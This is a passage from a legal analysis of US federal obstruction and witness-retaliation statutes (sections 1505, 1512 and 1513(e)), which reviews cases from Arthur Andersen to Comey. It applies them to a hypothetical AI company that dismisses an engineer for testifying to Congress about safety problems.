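The Supreme Court limited section 1512(b) in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* in 2005. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. As regulators began asking about Enron's accounts, people at Andersen reminded staff to follow the firm's policy on which documents to keep, and employees then shredded large quantities of paper. Prosecutors charged the firm with corruptly persuading its employees to withhold and destroy documents, and a jury convicted it.

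The Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had made two mistakes in explaining the law to the jury. The judge had said that jurors could convict even if the firm honestly believed its conduct was lawful. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that a person who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuades someone must be conscious of doing wrong. Persuading another person to withhold information from the government is not inherently wicked. For example, a mother may suggest that her son use his constitutional right to remain silent.

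The judge had also failed to require a connection between the shredding and any particular proceeding. A proceeding does not have to be pending, but the defendant must at least foresee one. Someone who tells colleagues to destroy documents under an ordinary retention policy is not guilty of corrupt persuasion if they have no particular official proceeding in mind.

The ruling on consciousness of wrongdoing would help a company that had politely asked an employee not to volunteer information. It would be less helpful to a company that had threatened someone, because the statute lists "threatens" as an alternative to "corruptly persuades", and a prosecutor who proves a threat does not need to prove corrupt persuasion. The requirement of a foreseeable proceeding is harder for prosecutors to avoid. In 2013 an appeals court applied it to every part of section 1512 that refers to an official proceeding,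 including the parts about threats and violence.

Suppose a company requires all new employees to sign an agreement that they will lose their equity if they discuss safety problems with anyone outside the company. If no congressional inquiry is expected, prosecutors would have difficulty showing that the company had a particular proceeding in mind. The case would be considerably stronger if the company emailed its safety team a reminder of the agreement on the day a Senate committee announced a hearing about the company's models.

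### *Fischer* and the limits of section 1512(c)

Congress added what is now section 1512(c) in 2002, partly in response to Enron. Its first paragraph punishes anyone who corruptly destroys or conceals a document or other object to keep it from being used in an official proceeding. The second applies to anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" an official proceeding. Read alone, the second paragraph could cover almost any improper attempt to interfere with Congress, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

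Prosecutors used it against hundreds of people who took part in the attack on the Capitol. One of them, a former police officer named Joseph Fischer, argued that it applied only to interference with evidence. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court largely agreed, ruling 6–3 that the government must prove that the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding.

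The decision did not narrow subsections (b) and (d), which were not at issue and define their own offenses. The majority relied on the rest of section 1512 to justify its reading. Congress had listed many ways of obstructing a proceeding, with penalties ranging from three years in prison to death. If the second paragraph of subsection (c) covered every kind of obstruction, much of that list would serve no purpose, and prosecutors could turn a three-year harassment case into a 20-year one by charging it under that paragraph instead.

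*Fischer* may even leave some room to use subsection (c) against an employer. The Court mentioned witness testimony among the "other things" that a defendant might impair. A company that frightened the engineer into cancelling an appearance would have made testimony unavailable to the committee, which is much closer to the Court's examples than breaking into a building is. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company acted corruptly, so charging the threat under subsection (b) would usually be simpler.

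### Can prosecutors still use section 1505 to protect a witness?

The 1982 act also removed the specific references to witnesses from sections 1503 and 1505 but left a general ban on obstruction in both. Courts soon disagreed about whether the general ban still covered pressure on a witness.

In *United States v. Hernandez* (1984), the federal appeals court in New York threw out a section 1503 conviction for threatening a witness, holding that Congress had meant to remove witnesses from that section entirely. The same year, the federal appeals court for the western states decided that section 1503 still covered forms of tampering that section 1512 did not list. Knapp argued that prosecutors could charge a threat against a witness under either section, a broader view that a third appeals court had suggested. The New York court reaffirmed its position in 1991, but by 2014 most of the appeals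 courts that had considered the question had rejected it.

Those cases were about witnesses in court, but the surviving part of section 1505 is worded much like the general ban in section 1503. According to the U.S. Code's *Obstruction of proceedings before departments, agencies, and committees* (2011), it still applies to anyone who obstructs Congress's "power of inquiry" corruptly or by threats. If courts applied the majority view to section 1505, a prosecutor could charge a threat against the engineer under that section as well as section 1512. The maximum sentence under section 1505 would be five years, instead of 20 under section 1512, but the prosecutor would need to prove only that the company had obstructed an inquiry or investigation, and could avoid arguing over whether a staff interview is an official proceeding.

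## Obstructing an inquiry, from Iran-Contra to the present

Since the cuts of 1982, only one clause of section 1505 has concerned Congress. It is a crime under that clause to influence, obstruct or impede "the due and proper exercise of the power of inquiry" by either House, one of its committees or a joint committee. Unlike section 1513, the clause does not list the kinds of harm that count, so a prosecutor could argue that dismissing the engineer obstructed the Senate committee's work.

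A prosecutor must prove that an inquiry was under way, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant tried to obstruct it corruptly, by threats or force, or through a threatening communication. The attempt does not have to succeed. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2010 that there had been relatively few prosecutions, and that most involved proceedings before federal agencies, which the statute also protects.

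The defendant's act must also have a real connection to the proceeding. In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), a case under section 1503, the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a federal judge who had lied to FBI agents while a grand jury was sitting. No one had shown that the agents would pass his lies on to the grand jury. The Court said that an act must have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with the proceeding, and in 2006 an appeals court applied the same test to section 1505.

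### Poindexter and the meaning of "corruptly"

John Poindexter was President Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. In 1986, congressional committees asked about both activities. Prosecutors said Poindexter misled the committees, and in 1990 a jury convicted him on five counts, two of them under section 1505.

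In 1991, the federal appeals court in Washington overturned all five convictions in *United States v. Poindexter* because the trial may have drawn on testimony he had given Congress under a grant of immunity. The court had a second reason for overturning the obstruction counts. A criminal law must give people fair warning of what it prohibits, and the court held that "corruptly" was too vague to warn someone that lying to Congress was obstruction.

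The court considered two meanings of "corruptly." The first was corrupting someone else, for example by bribing a witness to break a legal duty. That meaning was reasonably clear, but it did not fit a man who had told the lies himself. The second was acting with a wicked or improper purpose, which the court thought was no clearer than "corruptly" itself.

Congress responded in 1996 by defining "corruptly" for section 1505 only. The word now means "acting with an improper purpose, personally or by influencing another", which expressly includes making a false or misleading statement, and withholding, concealing, altering or destroying information. With this definition in the statute, someone in Poindexter's position could no longer claim to have had no warning.

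The definition is less clear on whether a dismissal can be corrupt. Congress chose "improper", a word the court had found unhelpful, and made it workable by adding examples. None of the examples resembles firing someone. A prosecutor could argue that "including" leaves room for other methods, and that an employer who fires one worker to keep another from testifying is "influencing another". That conduct would be closest to the meaning the court found clear in *Poindexter* if the second worker were under subpoena, because the employer would be pressing that worker to break a legal duty, which a worker invited to testify voluntarily does not have.

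### How informal an inquiry can be

A committee often starts asking questions long before it votes to investigate. *United States v. Mitchell* (1989) concerned two brothers from Maryland, Clarence and Michael Mitchell, whose uncle chaired the House Small Business Committee. The committee was looking into Wedtech, a military contractor, which paid the brothers to use their influence with their uncle to stop the inquiry. The brothers argued that section 1505 did not apply because the committee had never formally authorised an investigation.

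The appeals court upheld their convictions and rejected what it called "a myopic focus on formality". It said courts should look at all the circumstances and ask whether a committee was legitimately investigating something within its area of responsibility. Formal authorisation weighs heavily but is not essential, so the section can protect an investigation before the committee has authorised it. This would help the engineer if the company retaliated after a private interview with committee staff.

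The inquiry must still belong to one of the bodies that section 1505 names. Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Rules Obstruction of Office of Congressional Ethics Not a Crime* (2020) describes the case of a congressional aide who had obstructed that office, which examines complaints about members of the House. The appeals court in Washington found that the aide had not violated section 1505, because the office is not a committee. The law against false statements is broader and covers investigations by any "office of the Congress". By the court's reasoning, section 1505 probably does not protect questions that one senator asks a company without a committee's backing, even if the senator is acting on the engineer's letter.

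### BP and David Rainey

The main corporate case under the congressional part of section 1505 arose from the Deepwater Horizon disaster. An explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 men on 20 April 2010, and oil leaked from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP had to help the government estimate how much oil was escaping. The official estimate was 1,000 barrels a day at first, and rose to 5,000 after a government scientist produced a figure he described as highly uncertain.

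David Rainey, BP's vice-president of exploration for the Gulf, also estimated the well's output. His indictment alleged that one of his methods gave figures as high as 92,000 barrels a day, and that he manipulated another to stay close to 5,000. Some BP engineers had estimated between 14,000 and 82,000, and others between 64,000 and 146,000. An engineering supervisor warned executives by email against standing behind the 5,000 figure, since the well could be producing up to about 100,000.

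Rainey nevertheless told a House subcommittee on 4 May that 5,000 barrels a day was the most accurate estimate, according to the indictment. Ten days later Representative Edward Markey, who chaired the subcommittee, sent BP 15 questions about the flow and asked for its documents. Rainey was the main source of the company's answers. BP's reply left out the higher estimates and the supervisor's warning, and enclosed a memorandum in which Rainey defended the lower figure. Government experts later estimated the flow at about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 by the end.

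In November 2012 a BP subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to 14 charges and pay $4 billion in criminal fines and related payments. Most of the charges concerned the deaths, but one was obstructing Congress, which mirrored the grand jury's charge against Rainey. A judge accepted the plea in January 2013. BP's conviction shows that prosecutors can hold a company responsible under section 1505 for what an executive does on its behalf.

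The case against Rainey went badly for the government. He said he had acted in good faith and his estimates were honest. In May 2013 the trial judge, Kurt Engelhardt, dismissed the obstruction charge, partly because he doubted that a subcommittee was a "committee of either House". The appeals court in New Orleans reversed the dismissal a year later. In *United States of America v. David Rainey*, Higginson (2014) wrote for the court that a subcommittee is a kind of committee in ordinary English, and that courts had long read the same words in the contempt statute to include subcommittees. But he added that the section might not protect "unauthorized frolics" by part of the House, because these would not be a "due and proper" use of the power of inquiry.

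Rainey's lawyers based their defence on that remark, arguing that Markey had written to BP as an individual member, not on behalf of the subcommittee. They asked for documents and testimony from members and staff to prove it. The witnesses invoked the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress, and often their aides, from having to answer in court for their legislative work. Four staff members offered to testify for the prosecution, but only on topics they had chosen.

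Heberlig (2015), one of the defence lawyers, describes what followed in *Congressional Gamesmanship Leads To An Acquittal In Deepwater Horizon Case*. On 1 June 2015, with a jury already chosen, Engelhardt upheld the witnesses' privilege but ruled that Rainey could not have a fair trial on the obstruction charge without their evidence. He also excluded the testimony of the four who were willing to speak. Without it, he said, the government could not prove that an authorised inquiry had existed. That ruling amounted to an acquittal, so prosecutors could not appeal. Four days later the jury took less than two hours to acquit Rainey of the remaining charge, lying to federal agents.

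Heberlig, who was Rainey's lawyer, blames the members of Congress, but he also criticises the prosecutors. Congress had not referred the matter to them, and they never interviewed Markey. He advises prosecutors to avoid charges that depend on congressional testimony if they have an alternative. A case about the engineer's dismissal could run into the same difficulty. The company could demand evidence about who had authorised the inquiry from senators and their staff, who might refuse. A committee could reduce the risk by voting to open the investigation and keeping a record of the vote.

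BP pleaded guilty to misleading Congress, not to punishing anyone for informing it. Prosecutors did not charge BP with dismissing the supervisor who wrote the warning email. If BP had fired him for giving the email to the subcommittee, prosecutors would have needed a different legal theory, because the subcommittee would have received accurate information.

### Roger Stone and Randy Credico

The case of Roger Stone, a longtime adviser to Donald Trump, involved pressure on a witness. In 2017 the House Intelligence Committee was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Stone testified falsely to the committee about his efforts to learn what WikiLeaks planned to publish, and he said he had no relevant written messages when he had many. He also pressed Randy Credico, a radio host, not to contradict him. Credico invoked his constitutional right to remain silent and did not testify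 to the committee.

In November 2019 a jury convicted Stone on all seven counts: one under section 1505, five of making false statements and one of witness tampering. The section 1505 count covered his lies, his concealment of records and his attempt to stop Credico from testifying truthfully. Prosecutors therefore still treated pressure on a congressional witness as obstruction under section 1505, decades after Congress had removed witnesses from the section's text. The verdict does not establish that this reading of the statute was correct, because the lies were enough to convict him on that count.

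A judge sentenced Stone to 40 months in prison. President Trump commuted the sentence in July 2020, a few days before Stone was due to report to prison, and pardoned him that December. Stone had dropped his appeal by then, so no higher court reviewed the conviction.

### James Comey and later cases

In September 2025 a federal grand jury indicted former FBI director James Comey over his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee five years earlier. Roll Call's *James Comey indicted over testimony at 2020 Senate hearing* (2025) reports that the first count accused him of lying when he denied authorising a colleague to speak anonymously to the press. The second count, under section 1505, accused him of obstructing the committee's investigation. Comey denied wrongdoing and said the prosecution was vindictive. Days before the indictment, Trump had named him in a social media post demanding action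 against his adversaries.

A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because the prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan, had obtained the indictment by herself and the attorney general had not lawfully appointed her (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*). The judge did not decide whether Comey had lied or obstructed anything. The government appealed, and an appeals court heard the case on 15 September 2026. Two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment was fatal to the case, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. The court did not appear to have ruled by early December. If the government loses, it may be too late to indict Comey again for the same testimony, because the usual five-year limit expired less than a week after the original indictment.

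Prosecutors brought a similar accusation in October 2026 against two former FBI officials over what they told Congress about an investigation of Hunter Biden, the son of former president Joe Biden. CBS News' *DOJ files new charges accusing ex-FBI officials of obstructing, lying to Congress* describes a revised complaint, unsigned and unsworn, that prosecutors filed hours before a court hearing. A judge dismissed the charges on 2 November, but prosecutors could still ask a grand jury for an indictment, according to Deese (2026) in *Judge dismisses charges against ex-FBI officials over Hunter Biden testimony*.

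The House Judiciary Committee has also asked the Justice Department to prosecute Thomas Windom, who had worked on the federal cases against Trump. AlterNet's *GOP’s Jim Jordan issues 'flabbergasting' criminal referral for Jack Smith prosecutor* reports that the committee accused him of violating section 1505 by declining to answer its questions. As in the cases of Stone, Comey and the FBI officials, Congress had wanted information from the person accused. Section 1505 may therefore protect people who inform Congress, but it can also be used against them. If the engineer deliberately exaggerated the failed safety test, prosecutors could charge the engineer with obstructing the inquiry.

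Section 1505 also covers agency proceedings, and a recent conviction under that part did not depend on lying. In April 2025, Hannah Dugan, a state judge in Wisconsin, led a man out of her courtroom through a side door while immigration officers were waiting to arrest him. A jury convicted her of obstructing a Department of Homeland Security proceeding, and the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in *United States of America v. Hannah C. Dugan* (U.S. District Court, Eastern District of Wisconsin). The case offers some support for applying section 1505 to conduct other than deception, though helping a man avoid arrest interferes with officers far more directly than firing an employee interferes with a committee.

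### Can dismissing a witness obstruct an open inquiry?

If the company dismisses the engineer while the Senate committee still plans to hold a second hearing and interview three colleagues, the dismissal might obstruct the committee's inquiry. The Senate's 2026 inquiry into possible obstruction by Meta, the owner of Facebook, has made such questions practically important.

A prosecutor would argue that the dismissal was an attempt to influence what the committee heard next. The engineer might say less at the second hearing in the hope of getting the stock back, or might accept a settlement that required silence. The colleagues would have seen that testifying could lead to dismissal and the loss of stock. Because section 1505 covers attempts, the prosecutor would not need to show that any of them changed their minds.

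Case law on obstructing the courts gives this argument some support. In *United States v. Johnson* (1979), an appeals court held that a criminal case was still pending under section 1503 while the defendant had an appeal that could lead to a new trial. By analogy, the end of the engineer's first appearance would not end the committee's inquiry. The company's right to dismiss an at-will worker would not necessarily protect it. In *United States v. Cueto* (1998), another appeals court upheld the conviction of a lawyer whose obstruction included filing court papers, ordinarily a legitimate part of a lawyer's work, because he had done it for a corrupt purpose.

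The prosecutor could also cite Higginson, who repeated the rule that courts should read the general clauses of the obstruction laws broadly. He quoted a court's earlier statement that the methods of obstruction are "limited only by the imagination of the criminally inclined". But he accepted that a criminal law cannot reach further than its words allow, and he wrote before *Fischer*, in which the Supreme Court read another general obstruction clause more narrowly than prosecutors wanted.

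The company's best argument comes from the history of section 1505. The section contained both the general clause and the injury clause until 1982, when Congress replaced the injury clause with the narrower section 1513(b). If the general clause covered dismissals, prosecutors could use it to punish much of what Congress had left out of the new section. The prosecutor could answer that the two crimes were always different. The injury clause applied even if the inquiry was over and the employer wanted only revenge, whereas the general clause requires an attempt to interfere with an ongoing inquiry. The company's argument is serious, but it might well fail because most appeals courts have allowed prosecutors to use the similar general clause in section 1503 for pressure on witnesses.

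Proving the company's purpose would be harder. A manager who dismisses the engineer out of anger has retaliated but has not necessarily tried to obstruct anything. The prosecutor would need evidence that the manager was thinking about future testimony, and under *Aguilar* would also need to show that interference was a natural and probable effect of the dismissal. That would be difficult if the company had dismissed the engineer in a round of 40 layoffs and the committee had already heard everyone it wanted to hear.

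The case would be much stronger if a vice-president wrote to the three colleagues, "You have seen what happens to people who talk to the Senate." A jury could treat that message as a threat, and the prosecutor would then not need to prove that the company acted corruptly. Section 1512 would also cover the message if it was meant to prevent testimony at a hearing. Without such a message, the prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the dismissal itself was an improper way of influencing the colleagues. The company would cite *Poindexter* to argue that employers could not have known from section 1505 or the 1996 definition that a dismissal could be obstruction.

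The best-known decisions on section 1505 do not resolve this. Poindexter lied, the Mitchells used family influence, and BP withheld information. Stone's case comes closest because it involved pressure on a witness, but he applied the pressure before Credico was due to testify and had no power to fire him. A prosecutor who charged a company for dismissing the engineer would be asking a court to extend the law, and the rule of lenity would favour the company if the judge found the section seriously ambiguous.

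Prosecutors might find it easier to charge the company over what it later said about the dismissal. If the company told the committee that the engineer left because of a reorganisation, but its emails showed that the testimony was the reason, the false answer could itself obstruct the inquiry. Lying to a committee is one of the examples in the 1996 definition, and the charge would resemble the one against BP. The company could avoid this risk by declining to answer, unless the committee issued a subpoena.

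### After the inquiry closes

Section 1505 protects an inquiry that "is being had", so whether it covers a dismissal can depend on timing. Higginson cites a 1988 ruling in the prosecution of Oliver North, one of Poindexter's aides, which held that the obstruction must happen while Congress is exercising its power of inquiry. Dismissing the engineer after the committee has finished cannot obstruct that inquiry, even if the company is clearly acting in revenge.

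The end of an inquiry is not always obvious. A committee may publish a report and keep collecting documents, or it may stop work without announcing it. *Mitchell* was about how an inquiry begins, but its attention to the circumstances would also make sense in deciding whether one has ended. A court might find that an inquiry was still open if staff were arranging further interviews. A House committee's inquiry ordinarily ends with the two-year Congress in which it began. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the next House would have to take up any unfinished inquiry again.

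An employer could make obstruction harder to prove by waiting until an inquiry ended before punishing a witness. Alexander Vindman, an army officer on the White House staff, testified in the House impeachment inquiry against Trump in November 2019. The White House removed him on 7 February 2020, two days after the Senate trial ended in acquittal. It removed his twin brother, who also worked there but had not testified, on the same day. Prosecutors charged no one. Even willing prosecutors would have struggled to show that the removals obstructed an impeachment that was already over.

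A late dismissal could still frighten people who might testify in a future inquiry. Section 1505 does not cover that, because it requires an existing inquiry. The tampering statute does not require one, but under *Arthur Andersen* the company must at least have foreseen a particular proceeding. If the company wanted only to punish the engineer for the earlier testimony, prosecutors would have to use section 1513.

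## The 2002 crime of retaliating against informants

Section 1513(e) covers retaliation through a person's job, which section 1513(b) omits. Congress added subsection (e) in section 1107 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, had warned the chairman that the company might collapse because of its accounting. An outside lawyer soon advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

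The Senate wanted to let whistleblowers sue. *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002), from the Senate Judiciary Committee, recommended a bill to protect them from retaliation by their employers. Leahy (2002), the senator who wrote that part of Sarbanes-Oxley, later added an analysis of it to the official legislative history.

The House wanted criminal penalties. The Congressional Record's *Corporate Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002) includes the text of a House bill with the exact wording that became section 1513(e). James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, complained that the Senate's bill would only produce more lawsuits, and that a retaliator who lost one could escape the judgment by going bankrupt. Sarbanes-Oxley combined the House's criminal penalties with the Senate's civil lawsuits. The House debated its bill the day after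 members introduced it, so little legislative history explains the wording of the crime.

### What prosecutors must prove

The offender must act knowingly and with the intent to retaliate. A manager who approves 40 layoffs without knowing that one of the employees has spoken to the FBI does not have that intent.

The offender must also take "any action harmful to any person", which includes "interference with the lawful employment or livelihood of any person". Dismissal clearly qualifies. Cancelling the engineer's stock and calling other AI companies to warn them against hiring the engineer are also harmful. The word "lawful" describes the job, not the dismissal, so being free to end an at-will job does not by itself protect an employer. Fish's 1982 proposal would have punished only losses caused "unlawfully", but section 1513(e) has no such condition.

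The person harmed need not be the informant. If the engineer's husband worked in the company's sales department, dismissing him in revenge could be a crime. Section 1513(b) covers threats and attempts, but section 1513(e) does not mention either. A company that threatened to dismiss the engineer and then backed down might therefore not have committed this crime, unless the threat itself did some harm. Two managers who agreed to carry out the dismissal could be guilty of conspiracy, which has the same maximum sentence.

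The retaliation must be for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about the "commission or possible commission of any Federal offense". The informant does not have to be right that someone committed a crime. If the engineer truthfully told an FBI agent that an executive had shown investors a false test result, it would not matter whether prosecutors ever charged the executive. But the facts must be true, so someone who makes an honest mistake about them has no clear protection. Someone who reports a danger that involves no possible federal crime also has no clear protection, which is a serious limitation for AI safety disclosures.

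The maximum prison sentence is ten years. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) put the maximum fine at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a corporation, and described the section as an unprecedented and sweeping criminal whistleblower law that had attracted little comment. The section covers private as well as public companies, and information about any federal crime, not just fraud. It applies to conduct abroad, so a company could not avoid it by having a manager in London dismiss the engineer.

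### A lawsuit as retaliation

Leslie Camick, a Canadian, entered the United States in 2000 under the name of a brother who had died in infancy. He settled in Kansas with his partner, Lyn Wattley, and they tried to develop a locking manhole cover. The relationship broke down in 2011, and Camick drove to Arizona in a truck registered to Wattley. She reported this to the police, who listed the truck as stolen. Immigration officers discovered his real identity later that year.

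Federal prosecutors indicted Camick in March 2013, and the judge ordered him to avoid contact with Wattley, who was likely to be a witness. In July he filed a civil rights lawsuit against her and several officials over the report of the stolen truck. Prosecutors added a charge under section 1513(e), alleging that the lawsuit was an act of retaliation. A jury convicted him of that charge and six other crimes.

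The federal appeals court in Denver reversed the other six convictions but upheld this one. In *United States of America v. Leslie Lyle Camick*, McHugh (2015) explained for the court that the harm could be emotional, economic or of another kind. Camick argued only that the evidence did not show an intent to retaliate. McHugh replied that prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of intent and can rely on circumstantial evidence. Camick had waited two years to sue, until he knew Wattley would be a witness against him. A judge had dismissed his lawsuit because it stated no valid legal claim, and the government disputed many of his allegations. The jury could infer that he wanted to make Wattley defend herself against a hopeless case. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in *Camick v. United States* (2015).

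McHugh also rejected the idea that section 1513(e) is only about corporate fraud. Congress had placed it in an existing section on retaliation against witnesses and informants, as the Supreme Court had pointed out earlier in 2015. McHugh concluded that section 1513(e) "applies generally to retaliation against informants in any federal proceeding". That sentence would be weak support for a prosecutor in a case about a Senate hearing, because McHugh was discussing whether the crime had to involve corporate fraud, and Wattley had helped federal prosecutors, not Congress.

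An AI company that sued the engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement would have a better defence than Camick did. Camick had argued that convicting him violated his constitutional right to go to court, but he withdrew the argument, and the appeals court expressed no opinion on it. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), a labour case, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could not halt an employer's well-founded lawsuit even if the employer had sued to retaliate. *Camick* is therefore most useful against a lawsuit that has little chance of succeeding. A conviction can also bring the victim some money. The trial judge ordered Camick to pay the $8,315.50 that Wattley had spent on lawyers to defend against his suit.

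### Who counts as a law enforcement officer

Section 1515 of the U.S. Code (2023) defines a law enforcement officer as a federal officer or employee whom the law authorises "to engage in or supervise the prevention, detection, investigation, or prosecution of an offense". The definition also covers advisers, consultants and others who act on the government's behalf and have that authority, as well as federal probation and pretrial services officers.

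FBI agents and federal prosecutors clearly qualify. A state police officer generally does not, unless the officer is working for the federal government, for example on a joint task force. A company's compliance department does not qualify, so this section would not protect an engineer whom the company fired for an internal complaint.

### Does telling Congress count?

The best argument that a congressional investigator qualifies is that the definition is broad. It covers employees of the federal government, including those outside the executive branch, and a committee investigator is one. An officer doesn't need the power to arrest or charge anyone, because authority to detect or investigate an offence is enough. Committees have legal authority to issue subpoenas, and they often investigate conduct that may be criminal. If a committee's lawyer spends six months finding out whether an AI company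 defrauded the government, it seems natural to say that the lawyer is investigating an offence.

The Supreme Court's decisions on congressional power make this argument difficult. In *Quinn v. United States* (1955) the Court distinguished Congress's power to investigate from the powers of law enforcement, which the Constitution gives to the executive and the courts. Two years later, in *Watkins v. United States*, it reversed the conviction of a union organiser who had refused to name former associates to a House committee. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote, "Nor is the Congress a law enforcement or trial agency." In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over subpoenas for the president's financial records, the Court said that Congress may not issue a subpoena for the purpose of law enforcement.

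A committee can still uncover crimes. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), which arose from a Senate inquiry into leases of government oil reserves, the Court said a committee could demand information for its own purposes even if it might also be useful in lawsuits. But those purposes must be legislative. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) relied on this power in its referral of Thomas Windom. It described its work as an inquiry into how the Justice Department was run and left the department to investigate the suspected crime.

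None of these decisions interpreted section 1515, and a prosecutor could argue that they concern the limits of Congress's power, not the meaning of a definition. But the definition requires authority "under law" to investigate an offence, and the decisions explain what authority Congress has. A court would probably conclude that the committee's lawyer is investigating whether to change the law, even if the facts would interest a prosecutor.

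The wording of section 1513(b) also supports the company's position. It lists testimony at an official proceeding separately from information given to a law enforcement officer, while section 1513(e) covers only the information. If Congress had wanted section 1513(e) to protect its own witnesses from dismissal, it could have included testimony there too.

Sarbanes-Oxley provides an even clearer contrast in section 806, the civil protection that came from the Senate and is now 18 U.S.C. 1514A. It bars publicly traded companies from dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise discriminating against an employee for reporting certain kinds of fraud. It protects reports to "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency", to a supervisor, and to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". Listing Congress separately would have been unnecessary if it counted as a law enforcement agency.

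Courts normally assume that Congress acts deliberately when it includes words in one part of an act and omits them from another. That assumption is a little weaker here because the criminal section came from a House bill and the civil section from the Senate, so the difference may be due to separate drafting rather than a decision about congressional witnesses. But Congress enacted both sections together, and a judge would have to apply the text as enacted.

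The two provisions leave people unprotected in different ways. An employee of a public company who tells a senator about securities fraud can use section 1514A to seek reinstatement, back pay with interest and legal fees. The employee need only reasonably believe that the conduct was illegal, but must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days. If the same employee tells a senator about a federal crime unrelated to fraud, section 1514A normally doesn't apply, and section 1513(e) probably doesn't either.

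No court appears to have decided whether a congressional investigator can be a law enforcement officer under section 1513(e).

Some people who work for Congress have police powers. A Capitol Police officer is a federal employee with authority to investigate crimes, so information the engineer gave to one should qualify. An FBI agent on loan to a committee would be a harder case, because the agent might still hold law enforcement authority but would be using Congress's powers at the time.

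It is also unclear whether section 1513(e) applies if the engineer writes to a senator whose staff forward the letter to the FBI. Section 1514A protects an employee who causes someone else to provide information, but section 1513(e) refers only to "providing" it. A prosecutor would have a better case if the engineer asked the staff to forward the letter than if they did so on their own initiative.

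### The debate over Alexander Vindman

The White House's removal of Alexander Vindman in February 2020 led lawyers to argue publicly about whether section 1513(e) protects people who testify to Congress. Vindman had testified about President Trump's request that Ukraine investigate a political rival, Joe Biden.

Honig (2020), a former federal prosecutor, argued in *Trump engaged in witness retaliation. That's a crime* that the motive was obvious, because Trump had publicly complained about how Vindman reported the contents of his calls and the president's son had celebrated the removals on Twitter. The national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, denied that the removals were retaliation. Honig also rejected the argument that a president may dismiss staff for any reason. He wrote that a president who dismissed Vindman in return for $10,000 would be guilty of taking a bribe, so the power to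 dismiss someone is not a defence to every crime.

The bribery comparison is persuasive, and it would apply equally to a company with at-will employees. But Honig did not explain how testimony to a House committee was information given to a law enforcement officer. Ross Garber, a lawyer who specialises in impeachment, told Law & Crime (2020) that the section does not apply to congressional oversight or even to impeachment inquiries. He added that the president could probably claim legitimate reasons for the removals, because these were positions of trust.

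Turley (2020), a law professor who had testified against the impeachment, also doubted that a committee was a law enforcement officer. He argued further that Vindman had not reported a federal crime, because the House had not included one in its articles of impeachment and Vindman agreed that he had not seen one. This seems too strict, as the section covers information about a "possible" offence and does not require the informant to identify it. Turley also objected that Honig's reading would let witnesses keep their White House jobs indefinitely. But the section punishes only retaliation, so a president could still remove an aide for a different reason. It would be hard, though, to separate a loss of trust in Vindman from the testimony that had caused it.

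Prosecutors never tested either side's argument in court. As an army officer, Vindman had other protection that has no equivalent for an engineer at a private company. Anderson (2020) explained in *The Legal Limits on Trump's Reprisals Against Impeachment Witnesses* that the Military Whistleblower Protection Act covers communications with any member of Congress, including testimony, and that Vindman would return to a military career in which it applied.

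Vindman later filed a civil suit. Protect Democracy's *Vindman v. Trump Jr., Giuliani, Scavino, and Hahn* (2022) describes his claim that Trump's allies and White House staff members conspired to deter him from testifying and then to punish him for it. He relied on the same 1871 civil rights law as Michael Haddle. A federal judge dismissed the suit in November 2022.

### Telling both Congress and the FBI

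If the engineer tells both a Senate committee and an FBI agent that an executive lied to investors, section 1513(e) clearly protects the conversation with the agent. The prosecutor must prove that the company punished the engineer for that conversation and not only for the testimony.

Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew about the engineer's conversation with the FBI. The company may have known only about the Senate hearing, since Senate testimony is usually public and FBI interviews are usually private. Prosecutors would look for an email, a message from a company lawyer or a subpoena that revealed what the engineer had told the FBI, then ask who at the company saw it before the dismissal.

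Timing could help either side. If the company learned about the FBI interview on Monday and dismissed the engineer on Tuesday, three months after the hearing, a jury could reasonably connect the dismissal with the interview. If the company had known about the interview since January but dismissed the engineer only in the week after the testimony in May, the testimony would look like the reason. The evidence McHugh listed in *Camick* would also be relevant, including whether the company had a good reason for the dismissal, what it knew about the cooperation, and how it had treated the engineer before.

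The company may have had both disclosures in mind, especially if they contained the same information. Section 1513(e) punishes harm done to someone "for" informing an officer. The Supreme Court usually reads similar phrases, such as "because of", to require that the result would not have happened otherwise. On that reading, the company could argue that it would have dismissed the engineer for the Senate testimony alone. This defence might defeat the section 1513(e) charge, though it would be embarrassing, and risky if the committee's inquiry was still open, because prosecutors could use it to support a charge under section 1505.

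For the same reason, telling the FBI after the dismissal would not bring the dismissal under section 1513(e). The company could not have dismissed the engineer for something the engineer had not yet done. But the section would apply to later retaliation, such as a lawsuit.

### Suing under the racketeering law

A victim of retaliation can sometimes use section 1513(e) in a civil suit under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress passed in 1970 to fight organised crime. RICO lets people sue for three times their losses if a pattern of "racketeering activity" has injured their business or property. The act lists the crimes that count as racketeering activity. A pattern requires at least two of them within ten years, and they must be related to one another and either continue over a substantial period or threaten to continue.

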